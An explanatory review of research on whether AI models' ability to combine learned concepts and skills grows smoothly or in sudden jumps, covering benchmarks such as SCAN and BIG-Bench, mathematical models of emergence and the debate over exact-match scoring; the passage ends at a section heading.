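# Gradual or abrupt: forecasting how AI models gain the ability to combine what they know

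## What compositional generalisation is, and what counts as a jump

Compositional generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to combine things it has learned, such as concepts, skills or the steps of a procedure, in ways that its training data did not contain. Image generators and language models can both do this, but not reliably. Researchers disagree about whether the ability grows smoothly as developers train larger models for longer, or arrives in jumps that nobody could have predicted from earlier models.

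Suppose an image generator trains on pictures of large red circles, large red triangles and large blue circles, and a user then asks for a large blue triangle. Training has covered every part of the request but not the combination, where a part is any one concept, skill or step that a task requires. The model will succeed if it learned to vary colour separately from shape, but if it only memorised its pictures it will fail, perhaps by drawing the triangle in red.

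The shapes come from *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, in which Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on data of this kind. They also defined concept distance, the number of parts in which a new combination differs from the nearest combination in the training set. A large blue triangle differs from a large red triangle only in colour, so its distance is 1. If the training set also has small red circles, the model can fairly be asked for a small blue triangle too. Its distance is 2, because even the nearest training pictures differ from it in two respects. Experimenters deliberately keep such combinations out of the training data and treat success on them as evidence that a model does more than recall. Outside the laboratory, gaps occur without anyone arranging them, because ten properties with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations,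 and no training set covers them all.

### The systematicity debate and SCAN

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, so anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice". They held that neural networks only form associations and cannot account for this.

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their data set, SCAN, has 20,910 short commands such as "jump around left twice", each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for language tasks, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. With a random split, the best network got 99.8% of the unseen commands right. When the training set included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination, the best network got 1.2% of the combined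 "jump" commands right. In a separate test on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got 20.8% right.

Lake and Baroni also put a few combined "jump" commands back into the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, rising to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks improved gradually, at least as the number of examples grew, whereas a learner that had found the rule would need hardly any examples to get everything right.

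SCAN may not be a reliable test of whether models learn rules. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that it does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was meant to test, and that models which do well on it can do badly on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. Convolutional networks scored better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

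### Some training vocabulary

A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training step changes them slightly to reduce the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting its data. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The seed is the random starting point of a training run, so two runs can have the same data, size and settings but different seeds. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

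A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss, or some other score, to model size, data or compute. A common form is

L = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b come from fitting the curve to past runs. With b = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the gap between the loss and its floor, and the next factor of ten removes about 11% of what remains. Curves of this family fit well over a huge range, more than seven orders of magnitude according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

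Even with this regularity, a particular ability may improve abruptly, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and one ability may contribute almost nothing to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that scores on individual tasks change much more unevenly than loss does. Scores are also imperfect measures of ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists ways a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) can mislead. For example, test questions can leak into the training data, which raises the score without improving the ability. Leaks are especially damaging to tests of compositional generalisation, because a combination that appeared in training is no longer new.

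### Three horizontal axes

Graphs of progress plot a score against training steps, model size, compute or date. A jump on one axis may not be a jump on another.

Researchers plot a score against training steps by testing successive checkpoints of a single run. In a clear example from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the probability that a language model assigned to the correct answer stayed very small for most of the run, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

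When researchers plot ability against model size or compute, each point is a separate model, and they usually train only one per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, which need the same steps in a longer chain. They trained 200 models at each size, changing only the random seed. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. A curve drawn through one model per size can therefore rise steadily or jump, depending on which cluster each model happened to fall into. The share of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range, but at the small end, a cluster of highly successful runs appeared abruptly as the networks grew from two layers to three. The experiment therefore had a real threshold,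 but it was well below the size at which most runs began to succeed, and someone with a single run per size would probably have put it in the wrong place.

Plotting ability against release date combines the effects of size, data, architecture and training method, because models released in different years differ in all of these. Wei and colleagues give an example from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On 14 of its tasks, Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, did about as well as guessing. Google's later PaLM did better than guessing with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. These three models therefore seem to lose the ability as they grow when plotted against size, but gain it when plotted against release date.

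Wide spacing between model sizes can also produce a jump on its own. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats much-cited figures for three-digit addition, with accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest. With no model in between, the figures cannot show whether accuracy rose suddenly at some point in that gap or steadily across it.

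### Three meanings of "abrupt"

People who call a gain abrupt may mean that performance rose steeply, that nobody could have predicted the rise from what came before, or that the mechanism inside the model changed. These often occur together, but none of them implies the others.

Steepness needs a yardstick, since any curve looks steep if the graph is narrow enough. The research group AI Impacts measures it in years. A discontinuity, in its usage, is an advance well above the extrapolated past trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals, minus the years that actually went by:

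size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls one "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be surprising. If a field stands still for a century and then makes up the expected progress all at once, the formula gives a discontinuity of zero.

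Most advances fall far short of these marks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives as its AI example a 2007 leap in the ratings of chess programs, worth slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. The page excludes measures that start from zero, because without earlier progress there is no rate to divide by, and the first advance would count as infinitely large. A model that has never managed a certain kind of combination scores zero, or whatever guessing would earn, so the formula can't measure its first success.

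Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it. They sometimes shorten the definition to the part about smaller and larger models, and CSET objects that this version leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability. Taken literally, it would cover skills that a professional basketball player lacked at age five and learned through years of practice. The full definition, with its claim about extrapolation, is the useful one, but it doesn't specify what the forecaster should extrapolate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it leaps under a pass-or-fail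 score but climbs steadily under a finer one.

A steep rise can be quite predictable, as an example from outside AI shows. In 1957 the first intercontinental ballistic missile cut the time for a military payload to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, a large jump by AI Impacts' measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that a ballistic missile flies most of its course without power, so it cannot cross an ocean unless it is already going very fast. Rocket speeds had grown step by step, and for some time they had been rising faster than aircraft speeds. Anyone who followed both trends could plausibly have forecast that the transatlantic record would leap once rockets had the range.

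The third meaning concerns what happens inside the model. Much of the evidence comes from grokking, in which a network's performance on unseen cases rises rapidly long after it has learned its training cases. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed small networks that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. The researchers then measured how much of this mechanism was present at each stage of training. It had grown gradually while the score on unseen sums stayed flat. The score rose sharply only later, as the mechanism neared completion and the network shed what it had memorised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, describes such a jump as "a delayed readout of a slow internal change".

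In at least one case, the inside of the model also changed abruptly, and it did so before the behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on why researchers should study training as well as finished models, cites an experiment on language models in which an internal representation of syntax formed suddenly. By shifting when it formed, the experimenters confirmed that it caused a later sudden improvement in grammatical ability.

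Krakauer and colleagues would drop speed from the definition of emergence. They say a system shows emergence when it forms a new, more compact internal representation that supports its performance, even if this happens slowly. This usage is closer to that of physics, and it would include a model that gradually replaced memorised answers with a general method. But it helps little with forecasting, because a new representation can form with or without warning.

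How predictably models gain the ability to combine skills affects whether developers can use tests on today's models to anticipate what the next ones can do. Suppose a developer finds that a model can handle each step of a cyberattack but cannot chain the steps together. If the ability to combine follows a curve that can be extrapolated, that result helps the developer estimate when a successor will manage the whole attack. A steep curve still leaves some time to prepare, though less. If the rise is unpredictable, today's failure is poor evidence about the next model. CSET is concerned for much the same reason, since a sudden ability to find and exploit critical software flaws would be harder to handle than one that came predictably. Looking inside the model might give notice where behaviour does not, as the slow growth in Nanda and colleagues' networks suggests. But a forecaster has to choose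 what to measure before the ability exists, whereas Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already worked out the finished mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes working out the mechanism first as the usual order.

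## Mathematical models: how gradual learning of parts can produce a sudden whole

If a task needs several parts at once, a network can improve steadily at each part and still almost always fail at the whole. Okawa and colleagues saw this kind of pattern in their image generators and suggested that it partly explains the sudden gains of large models. Under their multiplicative hypothesis, progress on the parts multiplies rather than adds, so one weak part is enough to hold back the combination.

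### The multiplicative toy model

Their toy model has a task with n parts. At every time step, the network has a probability p of learning each part that it still lacks. It misses a particular part t times in a row with probability (1 − p)^t, so by step t it has learned that part with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the parts are independent and the network never forgets one, the probability that it has all n is the product of n such terms:

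P(t) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

To find the step T at which P reaches a chosen threshold Q, take the nth root of both sides, isolate (1 − p)^T and take logarithms:

T = ln(1 − Q^(1/n)) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With many parts, Q^(1/n) is very close to 1 − ln(1/Q)/n, which turns the formula into

T ≈ [ln n − ln ln(1/Q)] ÷ |ln(1 − p)|

The number of parts, n, now appears only inside a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in n adds roughly the same delay, about 45 steps at p = 0.05.

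| Parts (p = 0.05) | Step at which P reaches 10% | Step at which P reaches 90% | Steps in between | Ratio of the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 45 | 43 | 22 |
| 10 | 31 | 89 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 74 | 134 | 60 | 1.8 |

Okawa and colleagues describe learning as much sharper when a task has more parts, which is true relative to the time already elapsed. A task with one part takes 22 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 10%, whereas one with ten parts takes less than three times as long. The ten-part curve therefore looks abrupt on a graph with a logarithmic axis, the usual choice for model size and compute.

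Counted in steps, though, the rise gets longer, from 43 steps for one part to 58 for ten, and levels off at about 60 however many parts there are. Even at its steepest, the ten-part curve gains only about 2 percentage points per step, while a single part gains 5 in its first step. In this model, composition adds a long flat stretch before the rise. With 100 parts, P is still below 1% at step 60, although by then the network has learned any given part with a probability of about 95%. Tests of the whole task alone would show no progress during this stretch, but a forecaster could predict the rise by testing the parts and multiplying their success rates.

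The smooth curve is an average over many training runs. In any one run of the toy model, the network either has a part or lacks it, so the whole task becomes possible in a single step, when it learns the last part. The formula gives only the probability that this will happen by a given point in training.

### If the assumptions fail

The delay can disappear or grow if the parts are not independent. If the network learns them all at the same moment, perhaps because they depend on one shared mechanism, it gains the whole ability without delay. If each part is a prerequisite for the next, the waiting times add up. At p = 0.05, ten parts take 200 steps on average, compared with about 58 if the network can learn them in parallel, and the delay grows in proportion to n rather than log n.

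How suddenly the whole appears also depends on whether the parts are equally hard to learn. If nine parts have p = 0.05 and the tenth has p = 0.005, the whole goes from 10% to 90% between about steps 49 and 459, almost as slowly as the hardest part alone. The rise is sharp relative to elapsed time only if several parts finish at about the same time.

Forgetting limits how often the network has all the parts at once. If it loses each learned part with probability 0.005 per step, then in the long run it will have any given part about 91% of the time, but all ten only about 39% of the time.

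The assumption with the most evidence against it is that a network with all the parts can automatically combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context? (2025)* reports that success depends crucially on recognising that a task is a composition and matching the right skill to each step. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines (2026)* models a learner that has K separate skills and must also learn the weights with which it combines them. In the toy model, learning to combine would be an extra factor in the product. If the network learned this much more slowly than it learned the parts, that factor would determine when the combined ability appeared.

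The number of parts may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition? (2025)* studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. How hard a puzzle was to learn depended more on the form of the composition than on its length. In the toy model, by contrast, two tasks with equally easy parts and the same n have identical curves.

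### The learning curve of the parts

The logarithm in the toy model comes from assuming that the chance of lacking a part shrinks exponentially. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) works out the case in which this chance shrinks as a power law, a · λ^(−α), where λ is the scale of the model. Getting k parts of an answer right at once then requires about k^(1/α) times the scale needed for one part. With α = 0.5, ten parts need roughly 100 times the scale, whereas in the toy model ten parts only doubled the time to reach 90%.

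Alpay and Alakkad say that requiring more parts also sharpens the jump. It does on a graph of the score against the network's confidence in one part, but on a graph against scale, the same formula gives a more gradual rise, even with a logarithmic axis. With α = 0.5, the score for one part rises from 10% to 90% over an 81-fold increase in scale, while the score for ten parts needs a nearly 400-fold increase.

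Both kinds of curve may apply to the same network. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on error that falls exponentially with training steps but only as a power law with the amount of data and model size. The theory does not cover composition, but if the parts of a task followed these bounds, a task with more parts would need few additional training steps and far more data or parameters.

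### Combinations that arrive by doubling

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the scaling law for loss and ask what it implies about skills, without making assumptions about how training works. They model language as a large set of skills and a much larger set of short texts, where each text requires k skills picked at random. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations. A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill for which it correctly answers multiple-choice questions about the meaning. Its competence on a combination of skills is the same share among texts that require all of them.

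Arora and Goyal also assume that errors on these questions closely track the excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor L₀. In the scaling law they use, multiplying both parameters and data by ten roughly halves the excess loss.

This does not yet show that most skills improve, because the remaining errors could all fall on the same few skills. Suppose the model fails on a share θ of texts, and a share u of the skills each fail on a share v of their texts. Those skills would then account for uv/θ of all the links between failed texts and skills, although chance alone would give them only u. Arora and Goyal prove that such a concentration is practically impossible when

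H(θ) < kθ · D(uv/θ ‖ u)

Here H is the entropy, which measures how many different sets of failed texts there could be, and D is the relative entropy, which measures how far the concentration departs from chance. For example, if the model fails on 10% of texts and each text requires 8 skills, at least 80% of the skills have a failure rate no higher than about 31%. The guarantee is stronger when each text requires more skills, and with 16 skills per text this upper bound falls to about 24%.

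The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining the texts in pairs and counting a pair as failed if the model fails on either half. This at most doubles the failure rate, and each joined text contains k random pairs of skills. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the failure rate, it offsets the doubling, and the guarantee for pairs of skills is as good as it was for single skills before the increase. Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for groups of four, and another for groups of eight.

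Arora and Goyal give the example of 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be proficient at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10^32 of these combinations, so the training data could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

This account includes no separate threshold for combining skills. Combinations follow the single skills at a steady pace on a logarithmic axis of scale, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". By the doubling rule, a combination of ten skills still needs about 2,000 times the scale at which single skills became reliable. But the theorem only guarantees a minimum, so actual performance could exceed it, either smoothly or in jumps.

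The guarantee covers most combinations in text that mixes skills at random, but real text does not mix them at random. Legal vocabulary, for example, tends to appear alongside legal reasoning and seldom alongside organic chemistry. If two skills almost never appear together, a model could fail to combine them with little effect on its loss, and the theorem would not predict when it will start to succeed. The theorem also does not explain how a model combines skills. If combining is itself a skill, the theory relies on the scaling law already accounting for the resources needed to learn it.

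### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, work in the other direction, assuming that networks learn everything in jumps and deriving a smooth loss curve from that. In their model, knowledge consists of indivisible skills, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. The network learns the most useful skills first, and usefulness follows a power law: the kth skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions it helps with, a network that has the first n skills still has an excess loss proportional to

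Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α) ÷ α

This is a power law in the number of skills. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size and the loss falls with exponent α. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, n grows more slowly than the amount of data and the exponent is α/(α + 1).

The individual steps soon become tiny. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. With that exponent, the 1,000th skill helps with only about one prediction in 22,000, so learning it would change the overall loss too little to notice.

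To test the mechanism, they built a data set with 500 subtasks, the most common appearing far more often than the rarest. Each subtask asks whether a particular three of 100 binary digits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss declined smoothly. This confirms that abrupt improvements on individual subtasks can produce a smooth average curve. It is weaker evidence about language, since the data set was designed to consist of separate skills.

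On real text, the evidence was mixed. For some tokens, the Pythia models' loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret gradual improvement as the combined effect of several skills that each help a little. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one run per size. To roughly identify the skills, they grouped predictions by the parameters involved. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's predicted −1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

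A task that requires several of these skills at once becomes possible when the network learns the rarest of them. Requiring additional common skills causes no delay, unlike in the toy model, where every extra part makes the expected wait longer. The date can in principle be predicted from data, because if the rarest skill were half as common, the network would need twice as many examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities in this way, though the forecaster would have to identify the skill and estimate its frequency in advance. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining (2026)*, which extends the theory to limited data, repeating the same text would not help because it adds no new rare skills.

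The original model treats skills as independent, which *On the creation of narrow AI (2025)* names as one of its main limitations. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units (2026)* tests what happens when tasks share parts. Its tasks combine odd-or-even questions with the logical operation NAND, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. In a set of 32 tasks, the loss on one task fell to about half a bit, paused there, and then collapsed when the network learned the missing part, which other tasks also used. Half a bit is the expected loss when only one input is known, because that input determines the output half the time and leaves 0 and 1 equally likely the other half. A forecaster who knew the task's structure could have read the pause as a sign that exactly one part was missing.

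Other work disputes this account of when networks learn each skill. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution (2024)*, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning (2025)* finds that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model in which, with certain common training methods, the time to learn the nth skill grows only in proportion to n. Networks would then learn rare skills earlier than the frequency of those skills suggests.

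### A threshold in the connections

Percolation theory describes how separate clusters merge into one large cluster as random links accumulate. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to combinations of things and properties. Suppose the training data include a man who walks, a man who is stoic and a lawyer who walks. Walking links lawyers to men, so a neural network could infer that a lawyer may be stoic, even if no training sentence describes a stoic lawyer. A telephone that rings has no link to either and stays in a separate cluster.

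With E things and K properties, there are E · K possible pairs. If the training data contain a random selection of them, a large connected cluster first forms when the selection reaches about √(E · K) pairs. For 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. A network can infer only a few new combinations until the data pass this threshold, after which it can infer a growing share of all combinations. The large cluster starts near zero and grows in proportion to how far the data exceed the threshold, so the theory predicts a sudden change in slope rather than a jump to a high score.

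Lubana and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Each thing could have only some of the properties in its class. They trained a small language model to write sentences, unscramble them and build them around given words, supplying new sentences throughout training. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 steps, its ability to match subjects, verbs and objects rose suddenly from almost zero to almost perfect, and its scores on unscrambling and building sentences jumped soon afterwards.

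The AI model took longer to learn to match things to descriptive properties, which is the ability the percolation model describes. Its score on this task stayed low at first, then rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, reaching 30–35%. Memorising the pairs seen by the start of this rise would have given a score of at most about 20%, so the AI model must have been inferring some of the pairs.

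The theory also predicts that, with the number of things fixed, the turning point will come later in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the curves for descriptive matching lined up as predicted. The turning point for unscrambling descriptive sentences instead moved with the 3/2 power of that number, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things. They have no explanation for this. With an exponent of 3/2, quadrupling the number of properties would delay descriptive matching by a factor of two and unscrambling by a factor of eight. The percolation model predicted when the network would begin to learn which combinations were valid, but not when it could use that knowledge in a harder task.

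Later theories apply the same mathematics to skills. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus (2024)*, a model can do a composite task if a path connects every pair of the skills involved. This produces a sharp transition, unlike the gradual one in Arora and Goyal's theory. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling (2025)* puts the threshold at an average of one link per skill. Its simulated scores agree with published results on a mathematics competition, but the parameters were chosen to look plausible, so the agreement is weak evidence that real models have such a threshold.

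### When knowing every part is not enough

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) examines when the training data determine the answer to a new combination. Rydel's networks give each object a position and each relation a displacement, so following a relation means moving by a fixed amount. If relation z is equivalent to x followed by y, the network should learn displacements that satisfy z = x + y. It never trains on this rule directly and has to infer it from individual facts.

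A network can fit every fact perfectly with a displacement for z that breaks the law if the examples of z involve different objects from the examples of x followed by y. More training on the same facts does not reliably help. Such networks got only 3–11% of the new combinations right. After Rydel added a single fact that tied z to a known path, networks with two or three layers got all of them right, and single-layer networks got 77% within the same training time. A sample of the networks had every original fact right throughout, so unlearned parts could not explain the failures.

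One fact can also join two bodies of knowledge. Rydel trained networks on two groups of objects that shared relations but had no facts connecting them, then tested 80 comparisons across the groups. On average, the networks got at most one right. After Rydel added one linking fact and trained them for another 30,000 passes through the data, they got between 78 and 80 right. Ability would jump vertically on a graph against the number of facts, but it rose more slowly over training time, and the median three-layer network took 2,250 passes to get 72 comparisons right. In most cases the networks also temporarily forgot some of the facts they had learned, contrary to the toy model's assumption of no forgetting.

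Rydel could predict when a law would start to work. When the data determine a law, the error in a single-layer network is a sum of exponentially shrinking terms, whose rates follow from the structure of the training facts. In a separate experiment with 16 laws, Rydel calculated the time for each law from the facts and the network's starting state, without fitting anything to the observed curves. At least 98.8% of the predictions were within 25 passes of the actual time, although the laws took from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 passes to start working. These are linear networks in artificial worlds where composition is just addition, so the experiments don't show whether similar calculations would work for a language model.

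### Telling the models apart

An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by varying one factor at a time (the number of parts, their frequency or the links between them) and testing both parts and combinations at closely spaced checkpoints. It would need many seeds, because the toy model's curve is an average over runs.

| Model | When a combination starts to work | Observation that would count against it |
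|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues | When the network has learned every part | Combinations keep failing after every part has become reliable |
| Arora and Goyal | When excess loss has fallen enough for a group of that size | Most pairs still fail once excess loss is half what it was when single skills became reliable |
| Michaud and colleagues | When the network has learned the rarest part | Adding more common parts to the task delays it |
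| Lubana and colleagues | When training pairs link its parts into one large cluster | The turning point does not move with the square root of the number of properties |
| Rydel | When the facts determine the answer and training has had time to find it | Combinations appear in a different order from the calculated one |

Some of these observations have already been made. Rydel's networks had learned every relevant fact and still failed at the combinations, so in that setting a forecast based on the success rates of the parts would have been far too optimistic. The unscrambling result is similar evidence, because the delay grew much faster than the percolation threshold. In both cases, a forecaster would have needed to know how good the network was at each part, and also how the training data connected the parts or what else the task required.

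## How the choice of score makes progress look smooth or sudden

The way researchers score a real model partly determines whether its progress fits any of these accounts. Many of the jumps that started the dispute over emergent abilities come from tests that give credit only for a completely correct answer. In some cases, the same answers show steady progress when researchers mark them more finely.

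### The breakthrough tasks

The researchers who compiled BIG-Bench in 2022 rated its tasks on how steadily scores rose with model size and on how sharply they jumped at a particular size. They called the second measure "breakthroughness". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that the tasks with high breakthroughness included modified arithmetic, identifying chemical elements and spotting figures of speech. The BIG-Bench researchers also noticed that the jumps disappeared when the scoring allowed partial credit.

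Modified arithmetic, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, is also the first example in the paper by Wei and colleagues. Versions of GPT-3 trained with up to 1.2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, but the next version, with 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² operations, scored well above that. LaMDA stayed near zero until about 10²³ operations, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the task.

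Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their curves. They classed 67 as emergent, of which 25 first rose above guessing with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Another 58 improved smoothly, no model succeeded at 45, and 40 fitted none of these descriptions. The labels involve some judgement. For example, the chemical elements task is listed as smooth, although BIG-Bench's compilers had counted it as a breakthrough. Analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, contrary to what a theory of chained steps would predict.

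Another of the examples shows how a flat curve can mislead. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same general design, later did better than guessing, but only in its largest version, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute.

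### Why an exact-match score can leap

An exact-match score gives credit only if every part of the answer is right, while a partial-credit score gives credit for each part that is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that strict scoring had created most of the reported jumps. Suppose an answer takes L steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. Then

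exact-match score = q^L

expected number of wrong steps = L · (1 − q)

| Chance of getting one step right (q) | Wrong steps out of 50, on average | Exact-match score over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the exact-match score from almost zero to about 60%, while a partial-credit score for the same models would rise only from 90% to 99%.

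Schaeffer and colleagues then connect q to model size. If the loss on each step falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, with no floor, then q = exp(−(c/N)^a), where c and a are positive constants, and

exact-match score = exp(−L · (c/N)^a)

According to this formula, adding steps moves the curve to larger models but does not change its shape on a logarithmic axis. With a = 0.5, for example, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a nearly 480-fold increase in parameters, however many steps there are, while raising it from 0.1% to 10% takes only a ninefold increase. The overall climb is therefore gradual but begins abruptly, and a test with a few hundred questions will probably miss everything below 1%. Besides the score itself, Schaeffer and colleagues blame having too few test questions to detect rare successes and too few large models to fill in the curve.

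The independence baseline, q^L, is the success rate expected on a combination if its parts succeed or fail independently. Real errors may cluster. For example, a model that gets every step right on 90% of problems and every step wrong on the rest also has q = 0.90, but its exact-match score is 90% instead of the baseline's 0.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is false in practice and use it as an approximation.

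### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to get the right answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as q^L predicts.

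*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one token away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. This objection has some force, although a procedure for addition that almost works would also tend to produce single wrong digits. The survey also objects that the graph with extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look mild.

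The models are also widely spaced in size, like those in the three-digit addition figures. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Under the formula above with a = 0.5, an exact-match score would rise from 0.1% to about 26% across such a gap. The apparent jump is therefore compatible with smooth progress, but four models are too few to show that progress was smooth, even when measured by edit distance.

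For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed published BIG-Bench results. If jumps reflected real changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable score. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores, at most five ever showed a possible jump. In a separate list of hand-labelled emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise.

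The 92% would be stronger evidence if it were reported with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two scores. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The count of five scores depends on a formula that divides the range of a model family's scores by the median step between neighbouring models. The result depends much more on how flat the scores are before the jump than on how high the jump is. The survey gives the example of a family that scores 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which gets only 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100 that it attributes to Schaeffer and colleagues. A family with 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 90% would get 178.

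The third test deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the score rose abruptly. They found a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a strict score can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

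The paper says that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that it is disputing the earlier claims. Schaeffer was less guarded with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

### Jumps under finer scores

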